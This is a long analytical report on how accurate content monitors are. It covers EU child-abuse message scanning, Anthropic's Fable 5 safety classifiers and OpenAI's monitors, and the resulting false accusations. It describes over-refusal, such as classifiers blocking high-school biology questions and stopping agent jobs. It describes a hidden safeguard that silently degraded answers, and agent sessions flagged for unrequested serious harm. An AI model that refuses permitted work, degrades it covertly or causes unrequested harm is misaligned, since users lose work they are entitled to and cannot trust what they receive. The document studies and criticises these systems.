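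Anthropic has also partly checked its flags by having a model grade agent sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant harm comparable to deleting data from a live company database, or worse. Other flagged sessions may have contained lesser violations, so more of the flags may have been correct than these percentages suggest.

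OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor checked tens of millions of agent runs in five months, and no real conversation reached the highest level of severity. The monitor reviews runs within 30 minutes after they end and alerts staff when one needs investigation. Because the review comes after the run, a false alert takes up staff time but does not interrupt the agent, and the monitor cannot stop a harmful action before it happens.

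A lack of serious alerts can mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a new model for long tasks saw failures the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access to a limited group.

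## What police and platforms recorded when messages were scanned

In 2024 Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports of suspected child abuse images and related offences from the American clearinghouse NCMEC. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48.3%, were not. Meta gave an error rate of 0.12% for the same year. The two figures can both be right because the police and Meta measured different things.

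Many of the public figures on message scanning exist because of a temporary EU law. From 2021 to April 2026, the law let companies scan private messages for child abuse if they published yearly data, and required EU countries to count reports, identified children and convictions. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the companies' figures for 2023 and 2024 and the countries' figures for 2022 to 2024.

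### From the platform to the local police

Companies may report an image before any of their staff look at it. Google said its staff checked every newly discovered image before reporting it. For matches with known images, however, Google, LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft described auditing samples, according to the European Commission's 2023 report on the same law.

The reports go to NCMEC, which sorts them into two groups. An "actionable" report contains enough to start an investigation, typically user details, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report lacks such details, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2022 NCMEC classed 51% of reports as informational. A real abuse image with no usable user details also counts as informational, so the 51% is not the scanners' error rate.

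NCMEC then forwards the reports to the country concerned. In Germany, the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*, a yearly overview of sexual offences against minors, describes how staff first check whether the content is criminal, then look for leads and work out which local force is responsible, and finally pass the case on.

The number of reports has grown faster than some police forces can handle. According to Karner (2026), Austria's interior minister, the country received 15,882 reports in 2023 and 21,830 in 2025, while the federal unit for these offences has had five posts since 2018. That was nearly 4,400 reports per post in 2025. Karner told parliament that the police check every report, but the ministry doesn't count how many lead to a completed investigation. In Sweden, a national operation in 2023 worked through low-priority reports dating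 back to 2018, so a report about an innocent person could have waited five years before an officer looked at it.

### What the companies counted as errors

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo sent data to the Commission for 2023 and 2024. The table shows four of their error rates, including an older one from LinkedIn.

| Company and year | Counted as an error | Out of | Share |
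|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, late 2021 | 44 files that reviewers did not confirm as CSAM | 75 files reviewed | 59% |
| Yubo, 2024 | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action | All automatic grooming flags | 13% |
| Google, 2024 | 10 hash matches that reviewers rejected | 1,834 items flagged | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2024 | About 1,800 items restored after an appeal | About 1.5 million items acted on | 0.12% |

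LinkedIn's software may have made very few mistakes, even though the company's figure looks the worst. In the second half of 2021 LinkedIn processed 8 million images and videos from the EU, and 31 of its 75 suspicions were confirmed as abuse material. If software raised all 75, it wrongly flagged only about one innocent file in 180,000. Most of the flags were still wrong because confirmed abuse material was even rarer, at about one file in 260,000. With so small a sample, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 53%. Of the 31 confirmed files, 25 were new material, which is harder to detect than known images. LinkedIn gave no such figure for 2022.

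Google's error rate covers only hash matching. In 2024, its reviewers rejected 10 flagged items, and the company reported 503 accounts to NCMEC and restored 19 accounts after appeals. If those 19 were among the 503, Google withdrew about 3.8% of its accusations against account holders, seven times its error rate per item. Google didn't explain why it restored the accounts. Other people may have used them, in which case the matches were correct but the accusations against the account holders were false.

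Meta's 0.12% counts only the errors it corrected on appeal. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million decisions, and Meta reversed 2.3% of those. If Meta was wrong equally often when nobody appealed, it made about 35,000 errors in total instead of 1,800. The real number is probably below 35,000, since innocent users have more reason to appeal, but some of them may have given up or been too ashamed to try.

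The appeal rate can also change quickly. The share of items that users challenged rose from 0.4% in 2022 to 7% in 2023. Meta's error rate rose from 0.06% to 0.32%, while its overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeeded, fell from 12.8% to 4.6%. Meta's accuracy therefore got worse as measured by error rate but improved as measured by overturn rate.

Yubo looks for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Its error rate fell from 20% in 2023 to 13% in 2024. It identified 3,742 grooming cases in 2024, so if its software first flagged all of them, moderators dismissed roughly 560 other flags. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, although it had reversed decisions about 34 items.

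No company gave separate error rates for each technology it used. The Commission provides some figures from developers instead. It reports that Thorn's classifier for abuse images can reach a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". This confuses two measures, because a false positive rate can't be calculated from precision without a base rate. In both 2023 and 2024, Microsoft identified about 2.7 abuse items per million it processed. On similar traffic, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false flags for every 3 correct ones, a precision of about 0.3%.

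### Why half the German reports were not criminal

NCMEC reports to the BKA rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024. According to a parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2025), 89,336 of the 180,287 reports received in 2023 were relevant, so 50.4% were irrelevant. In 2024, the irrelevant share was 48.3%.

*Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer's attack on the EU scheme, puts the scanners' "actual error rate" at 50–75%, citing the German police and a former EU commissioner. The police see only the items that companies report, so the German figure is closer to a measure of precision than of the false positive rate, and it has several problems even as a measure of precision.

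One reason a report may not describe a crime is that the law differs between countries. American companies report material under American law, and the BKA then applies German law. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives don't describe crimes under Swedish law. Other countries mentioned images that showed a child being exploited but were not criminal under their laws. A scanner could identify such an image correctly, yet the police would have no offence to investigate.

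A parent's photograph of a child in the bath has the same hash and classifier score whether it is in the parent's own account or in a stranger's collection of abuse images. The police may be able to tell the two cases apart by looking at the rest of the account, which the scanner may never have processed.

Lists of known images also contain mistakes. If someone wrongly adds a lawful picture to a list, the software will correctly match copies of it, but every resulting flag will be wrong. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission that their analysts check listed images or the quality of existing hashes to reduce such errors. The police can misclassify material as well. Meister (2026) notes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA itself has sent out false reports of alleged child pornography.

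NCMEC's figures for each country don't show which reports came from private messages and which from other services, so the 48.3% can't measure the accuracy of message scanning alone.

All these error rates can therefore be true at once. Suppose a company scans 100 million images and flags 1,000. Its reviewers reject 10, which is 1% of the flags but one in 10 million of the images. The company reports the other 990 and later restores two after appeals, an error rate of 0.2%. The police decide that 470 of the 990 reports, or 47%, describe nothing criminal in their country.

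Meister calls the irrelevant reports false reports, and a person whose lawful family photo was sent to an American clearinghouse and then to the federal police would probably agree. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, objected that many of these reports intrude on the privacy of minors, the group that scanning is meant to protect.

A criminally relevant report doesn't necessarily lead to a dangerous adult either. UBSKM's *Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026) counts 34,819 suspects in German cases of child abuse images in 2025. Of these, 15,161 (44%) were under 18, including 7,481 children under 14, who are too young to be prosecuted in Germany. Many had filmed themselves or forwarded something to friends without thinking. Not all of these cases began with scanning, but they show that a correct flag can put a child under police suspicion.

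Much less is known about what happens after the BKA judges a report relevant. Its president, Holger Münch, said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. He also said that the BKA had passed cases from the 2024 reports to the responsible state authorities about 16,000 times. If the 75% refers to relevant reports, about 80,000 reports had a known suspect, or five for every case passed on. This is possible because the police combine reports about the same person, but Münch may have been counting something else.

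In September 2026, members of the AfD party were still asking the government how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*).

### Children identified and offenders convicted

The Commission concludes that countries identified thousands of children in the period and that companies removed millions of images and videos from circulation. Its table lists 22,473 identified children for 2024, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figure includes abuse cases that had nothing to do with the internet. The 3,129 children in other countries also include some whose cases didn't begin with a company's report. Over three years, Austria counted 25 children whom the police identified from NCMEC reports.

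Convictions are also hard to trace, as only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures cover just those resulting from NCMEC reports. From 2022 to 2024, Estonia had 18 such convictions and Sweden had 232. Sweden received about 63,000 reports over those years, or roughly 270 for each conviction. This ratio understates the reports' effect, since several reports may concern one suspect and many cases had not reached a final judgment.

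The number of reports alone is not very informative. Ireland received 13,334 in 2024 and identified 73 children, but did not publish how many reports concerned lawful material or were useless. Its 72 "convictions" for that year were charges and summonses. Denmark's figures are more informative because they include the number of cases opened. Its police opened 2,097 in 2024, about one for every five reports they received, down from one for every three in 2022.

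Police and child-protection groups nevertheless have a strong argument for scanning. Many victims can't report abuse themselves, and an image may be the only sign of it that anyone outside the home sees. Some reports also concern children in immediate danger. NCMEC's grooming reports about the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, and France received 28,737 reports in 2024 about sexual blackmail for money and the corruption of minors. Even low precision may be acceptable if one correct report stops abuse that would otherwise continue for years.

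Mertens, a member of the European Parliament from Germany's CDU, says about eight in ten investigations of child sexual abuse begin with reports from online platforms. German police recorded 52,455 cases involving sexual images of children or teenagers in 2024. If each of the 16,000 cases Münch mentioned became one recorded case, they would account for about 30% of the total. Germany's figures give the claim little support, but they don't refute it, because other countries may depend more on platforms and a single report can uncover several offences.

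Child-protection officials want other methods as well as scanning. Kerstin Claus, Germany's commissioner on child sexual abuse, described undercover operations, in which investigators pose as children, as essential, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Flut von Material*. Those operations target people who approach a child, without searching everyone else's messages.

### What the Commission concluded about proportionality

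Platforms scanned messages under a derogation, an exemption from the ban on reading private messages. The law required the European Commission to judge whether scanning was proportionate, that is, whether its benefit to children justified the intrusion on everyone else. In 2025 the Commission wrote that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but it concluded that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate".

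Breyer objects that a lack of evidence against a measure is not evidence for it, and that lawmakers who suspend a right should have to show that the suspension works. The objection is persuasive because much of the missing evidence concerned the intrusion on privacy. The companies did not tell the Commission whether they had used the least intrusive methods available or assessed the privacy risks beforehand. Google, Meta and Yubo did not disclose how much content they had scanned, and Microsoft gave only a worldwide total. None of the companies used the standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late.

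The countries' data had large gaps as well. Portugal provided no report counts, and Spain provided none for 2023 or 2024. Poland counted 9,293 reports in 2024, while NCMEC listed 79,174 for the country. Greece counted 123, while NCMEC listed 16,737.

The Commission was right, though, that no fixed number of rescued children could settle the question. A count of convictions doesn't measure what it means to a child for abuse to stop. But a count would help show whether scanning produces these rescues or the police would have made most of them by other means.

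### The months without a legal basis

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted against extending the exemption, and it ended on 3 April. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. The detectives' union BDK said that Europe must not let a working source of leads disappear without a replacement.

The expected fall in reports had not happened by late June, when Meister reported that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC, compared with an average of 562 in 2024. About half were still not criminally relevant. Monthly numbers had dropped slightly, but the BKA said that they often fluctuate and that it could not link the drop to the end of the law.

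Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary. The figures support this only in a limited sense, because the largest companies never stopped scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The lapse therefore tested the loss of the exemption but hardly tested an end to scanning. The result could be very different if a court rejected the companies' other legal grounds.

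Reports would have continued even if message scanning had stopped completely. In 2024 only 36% of NCMEC's reports about the EU came from chat, messaging or email services. Another 41% came from social media and gaming platforms, though some of those came from built-in chats. A moderate effect would also have been hard to see within three months, because the numbers can change sharply for other reasons. Reports about France fell from 310,519 in 2023 to 150,684 in 2024, while reports about Germany rose by 14%, although the same EU law applied to both countries.

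An earlier change came closer to a test of scanning itself. Between 2023 and 2024, reports about the EU from messaging services fell by 59%, from about 832,000 to 344,000. NCMEC attributes part of the drop to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Over the same period, the number of identified children rose from 2,666 to 3,111, excluding Germany, whose count includes offline abuse, and Malta, which changed its source. That number might have fallen if the lost reports had been essential to finding victims. But investigations take time, so some of the children identified in 2024 may have been found through reports made in 2023, and many of the others were never connected to a scan.

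## How often deployed AI services block, downgrade and report their users

The EU's temporary law required platforms to publish yearly data on message scanning, including error rates. AI companies mostly choose which figures to release about their monitors. Anthropic has released several for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, but they measure different things, and none is a false positive rate.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

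On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who connected their own software to Fable got a refusal with a reason unless they had set up a fallback.

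Anthropic announced that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure of 0.05% of queries, from Cunningham and colleagues, describes an earlier system that screened only for help with weapons of mass destruction. Fable kept safeguards of that kind and added broader ones. The two figures also use different units, sessions and queries. If a session consists of ten independent queries, a flag in 5% of sessions means a flag on about 0.5% of queries, ten times the rate of the older system.

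The 5% includes correct flags, so it isn't the false positive rate. But there can't be more correct flags than real attempts to cause harm. If one session in 10,000 was a real attempt and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, only one flagged session in 500 would be a real attempt, even if the classifiers caught every one.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show how unevenly the flags fell. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published anonymously, reports a small test in which Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

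| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. The author concludes that the classifier was stricter with school biology than with virology, but with only 15 questions per subject, the gap could be due to chance. The computer security result is also weak evidence, since a classifier that blocked 18% of such questions would still have a 5% chance of blocking none of 15. Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers to stop practical hacking work, which exam questions don't test.

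In this test, Fable ran inside Claude Code, which reported each block as an error and told the user that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. The ordinary app showed a milder notice. A journalist who asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online got an answer from Opus 4.8, with a warning that the safeguards "may flag safe, normal content as well", according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). Other customers also complained of refusals. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, noted that earlier models had annoyed security researchers in the same way.

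### Test scores that mixed two models

Organisations that test AI models need to know which model answered. This was hard with Fable 5 because Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to search the logs and sort the tasks by hand. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the model sometimes switched from Fable to Opus halfway through a task. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks.

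The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks and counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. The two scores on its overall index were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, treating refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. If Fable would have done about as well on the questions it refused as on the rest, it refused about 40% of the questions.

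A company choosing a model for laboratory or security work would have learned very little from the overall index. In Anthropic's own tests of security work, Fable's results were close to those of Opus 4.8 because Opus was doing the tasks.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions. It said it would post those results if it could test without handing over the questions. The scores that evaluators did publish may have gone out of date quickly, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model.

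### The safeguard that users could not see

One of the launch safeguards deliberately made Fable's answers less useful without telling the user. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's description of the safeguard, which the company has since removed from the system card. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it answered, and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

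The share within those organisations would have been much higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. Companies that develop AI models probably send far more than average, so the percentage would be lower, but almost certainly still many times 0.03%.

Critics found the passage in the 319-page document within hours. Goldman (2026) collected some of the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests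 would in future fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to reduce false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement to developers in which the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker learns from each notice which wording failed and can keep rephrasing until a request passes, so the company has to block a wider range of requests to stay safe. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers learn less from it.

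This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Apple had also planned to hide match results from phones, but its plan required human review before any penalty, while Anthropic's hidden safeguard took effect immediately. A user whose harmless request was flagged got a worse answer and had no reason to rephrase the question, try another model or complain. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can improve its classifiers, but users can't report a block they don't know about. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check the company's claim that there were "very few false positives".

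The hidden safeguard also affected people whose requests never triggered it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that any AI researcher who got a disappointing answer would now wonder whether Anthropic had sabotaged it. On this view, a visible fallback that occurs ten times as often does less damage, because users know when it happens and still get an answer from a good model.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company justified this by saying that its terms forbid customers from building competing AI systems with Claude and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

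Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version of the safeguard, but did not say how many. In September it listed AI development, biology and distillation as the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Without the rates themselves, this only weakly suggests that making the safeguard visible didn't force Anthropic to block a very wide range of requests.

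### How the boundary moved after launch

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had persuaded Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a figure.

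These extra false positives may have brought little added security. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8 and several others found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Flagged requests now fell back to Opus 4.8, so an attacker could in principle still get the same help.

Anthropic's explanation of the safety margin makes the change look even stranger. The company had given Fable a larger margin than any earlier model so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic thought the margin had worked this way against the Amazon technique, but it still tightened the monitor while the government was keeping its model off the market. One argument for tightening it is that a technique that reaches harmless material today might lead to something worse with more work.

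Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on its August rewrite of the biology rules, and reported that the changes reduced biology-related fallbacks in general by 85%. Its September announcement of the next model, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the 85% drop as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, biology fallbacks as a whole probably fell by less than 85%, because requests about virology or drug design still went to a weaker model.

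Neither description gives the rate before or after the change. If Fable had been blocking every high-school biology question, as it did in the small test in June, an 85% reduction would still leave about one in seven blocked.

Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the release as an attempt to address customers' concerns as well as to offer a more intelligent model. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, but elsewhere in the same announcement it called this 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, because a monitor that makes as many mistakes as before will still intervene less often if the company forbids less. Part of the drop came from such a rule change, since Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to search for software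 vulnerabilities, which it did not allow Fable 5 to do.

Anthropic's definition of a false positive also varies. In August, Anthropic counted very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives, although it blocked them on purpose. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which would leave those requests out. Under the system card's definition, a company could block a very wide margin of harmless requests and still report a false positive rate close to zero. Anthropic also says in the system card that it chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 was more capable, and that the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

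For the current model, Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states only that "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models. On its help page for the Fable models, Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, even though the models can help with routine security work. Neither source gives a percentage, so the launch figure of less than 5% of sessions is out of date, and Anthropic has not published a newer figure.

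Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to make it more expensive to attack the safeguards with large numbers of test requests, according to the same page. It does this only in the three categories where it considers false positives least common. One of them is biology, where the small test in June found the most blocking. The biology safeguards may have improved that much since, but the ranking also depends on what counts as a mistake. If Anthropic means to block drug design, it is not a false positive when a drug designer's ordinary work falls back to Opus.

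More people may now encounter these classifiers, even if each has become more precise. Anthropic has put biology safeguards similar to Fable's on Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most everyday work. Requests to Opus 5.5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design fall back to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own. Opus 5.5 also has classifiers for a small set of AI-development tasks.

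### Anthropic's case for releasing early

Anthropic defends the broad classifiers it used at launch by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. The dates fit this claim, since the improved classifier arrived about two months after the launch. Export controls kept Fable offline for nearly three weeks of that time, so the early release gave users about 40 extra days with the model.

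*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that users whose sessions fall back to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time, because Anthropic was never going to release Fable without safeguards. The blogger triggered the classifiers only once, by asking Fable about its own system card, and Opus handled that question well.

This argument is convincing for people who occasionally ask about biology, because they got the answer they would have got before Fable existed. It is less convincing for someone who leaves an AI agent working alone, because a single blocked request can stop the whole job. It also doesn't help evaluators who couldn't tell the models apart, and it doesn't justify hiding a safeguard.

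The defence also holds only if the classifiers had to be so broad. Anthropic said it no longer relied on its older, narrow weapons classifier because well-resourced attackers might disguise dangerous research as ordinary work, and because its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, models of Fable's class were better than software built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained the models for the task.

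These are good reasons to restrict virology and molecular design, but not to block a question about giraffes. The classifier blocked that question because Anthropic had not yet taught it to separate school biology from research. Anthropic had put more people on cybersecurity, where it doubled the number of researchers and engineers in the month before launch. The block therefore resulted from Anthropic's timetable and priorities as well as from the danger itself.

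The evidence on what the classifiers prevented comes from tests. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. An outside partner sent Fable harmful cybersecurity requests, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less time but made some progress towards a universal jailbreak.

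These results suggest that the classifiers have high sensitivity to the attacks testers tried. They can't show how many real attackers the classifiers stopped, or whether a narrower classifier would have stopped the same ones. Comparing the harm from false positives with the harm from missed attacks would require knowing both.

### Reports to the child-abuse clearinghouse

Reports to NCMEC can have far more serious consequences than fallbacks. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That was 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the first half of 2025. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026.

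None of these numbers is a count of people. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, for example when the same image appears in different accounts. The total also includes supplementary reports, which OpenAI files when it has more information about a serious case. A single report can contain several images or videos. The 126,597 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, but some of that content appears more than once.

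The 69% rise could therefore mean that more people used OpenAI's services to exploit children, that the company had more users, that it detected more of the same behaviour, or that it filed more reports per case. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI has many more users, and its products can generate images, while Claude models produce only text. Anthropic says it scans material that users upload to its own services.

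Hash matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports (84%), and the classifier for new images produced 2,018 (13%). Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of Anthropic's total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.

The 12,614 reports are probably more reliable than the 2,018, because somebody had already identified the listed images as abuse. Even a correct match doesn't show who uploaded the image or why.

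Neither company's counts include the number of reports that were wrong, so readers can't calculate precision from them. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of innocent images scanned. Suppose that Claude's users uploaded a billion innocent images in those six months. At the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash, about one false match in 33 million photographs, hash matching would have produced about 30 false matches, a tiny part of the 12,614 reports. Even if all 2,018 of the classifier's reports were false, its false positive rate would be only about two per million innocent images. When a service scans this many images, a classifier can have a very low false positive rate whether its reports are all correct or all false.

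Neither company's figures show how many of its reports NCMEC considered useful or how many led to an investigation. In Germany, almost half of the reports from all platforms described nothing criminal, but that share can't be applied to AI companies, whose mix of images and users may be very different.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about 160 reports to NCMEC for every government request for user data it received. It received 794 such requests, of which 146 asked for the content of conversations or files and 28 were emergency requests.

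## Case reports of people wrongly accused, and of a danger not reported

The figures companies publish don't show what happened to the people they reported. Journalists have followed a few of their cases, including those of two American fathers whom Google reported in 2021 over photographs they had taken for their sons' doctors.

### Two fathers and their sons' doctors

Kashmir Hill told the fathers' story in The New York Times in August 2022, using only their first names. Mark, who lived in San Francisco, noticed one Friday night in February 2021 that his toddler's penis was swollen. Because of the pandemic, a nurse arranged a video appointment for the next morning and asked the parents to send photographs in advance. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection.

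Mark's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. They were new, so they couldn't have been on a hash list, and the flag almost certainly came from Google's classifier for unknown images. Google's process then required a person to confirm that the photos were abuse material. Two days after Mark took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". It also searched the rest of the account and flagged a private family video from six months earlier. A report went through NCMEC to the San Francisco police.

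Mark appealed and explained about the infection, but Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason. He had used Google for his email, contacts, family photos and mobile phone service, and he lost them all. Without his phone number, he could not get the security codes he needed to log in to accounts elsewhere.

Meanwhile, a police investigator had obtained a warrant for everything Google held on Mark, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark but couldn't, because Google had shut down the phone number and email address he had for him. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He sent Google the police report with a new appeal, and Google refused again.

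Cassio, a father in Houston, had almost the same experience that week. A paediatrician had asked for the photos. Cassio was buying a house when Google closed his account, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to use a different email address. The Houston police called him in, looked at his messages with the doctor and quickly cleared him. Google did not restore his account either.

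Human review is supposed to catch this kind of mistake. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness in Mark's photos. Looking more closely might have helped, but Cassio's correspondence with the doctor is what cleared him, and a reviewer who sees only the picture has no such evidence. American law requires companies to report apparent CSAM, and a reviewer who knew nothing about the doctor had some reason to make the report. Google's refusal to reopen the accounts is much harder to defend. By then the police had seen far more evidence than Google's reviewers had, and no law required Google to keep an innocent man's account closed. Google stood by its decisions when Hill asked about them.

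Cases like these can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. Most companies count an error only when they reverse a decision, so by that measure Google made no error in either father's case. NCMEC announced that in 2021 it had alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, and Hill reported that the two boys were among them.

### Banned from Instagram

In July 2025 BBC News reported on three men whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Instagram suspended David, from Aberdeen, on 4 June. He appealed the same day, and the company then permanently disabled his Instagram and Facebook accounts. He lost more than ten years of messages, photos and posts. He told the BBC that he had lost sleep and felt isolated, because such an accusation is hard to mention to relatives or colleagues.

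Faisal, a student in London, had started to earn money from art commissions through his Instagram page when the company banned him, two days after it banned David. Instagram rejected his appeal within minutes. After he got the account back, he still worried that the ban might turn up in a background check.

The BBC raised both cases with Meta, which owns Instagram, on 3 July. Meta restored David's account within hours and Faisal's after about five hours, and it emailed both men the same apology. Salim, the third man, also took his case to journalists and regained his accounts almost a week after losing them.

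Meta declined to comment on the three cases, and David never found out what had triggered his ban, so it is unclear whether a hash match, a classifier or something else was at fault. Meta reversed the bans within hours of a reporter's inquiry, which suggests that the evidence was weak. The official appeals had failed, so most people in the same position would have stayed banned. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, although the BBC did not verify each claim and not all of them concerned children.

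None of the three men described a police visit. But Meta, like Google, must report apparent child exploitation to NCMEC, and a user who gets an account back may not know whether a report is still on file.

### The account that OpenAI closed in June 2025

Companies have more discretion over threats of violence. American privacy law generally forbids them to hand over users' conversations without a judge's permission, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The law makes exceptions for child exploitation and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a company has to judge for itself whether a conversation amounts to such an emergency.

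On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fuel and fireworks outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the explosion injured seven people. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. OpenAI found these messages only after the police had named him. It then created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where an automated monitor alerts staff when a user seems to be moving towards something dangerous. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time.

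In June 2025 the monitoring system flagged a Canadian user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

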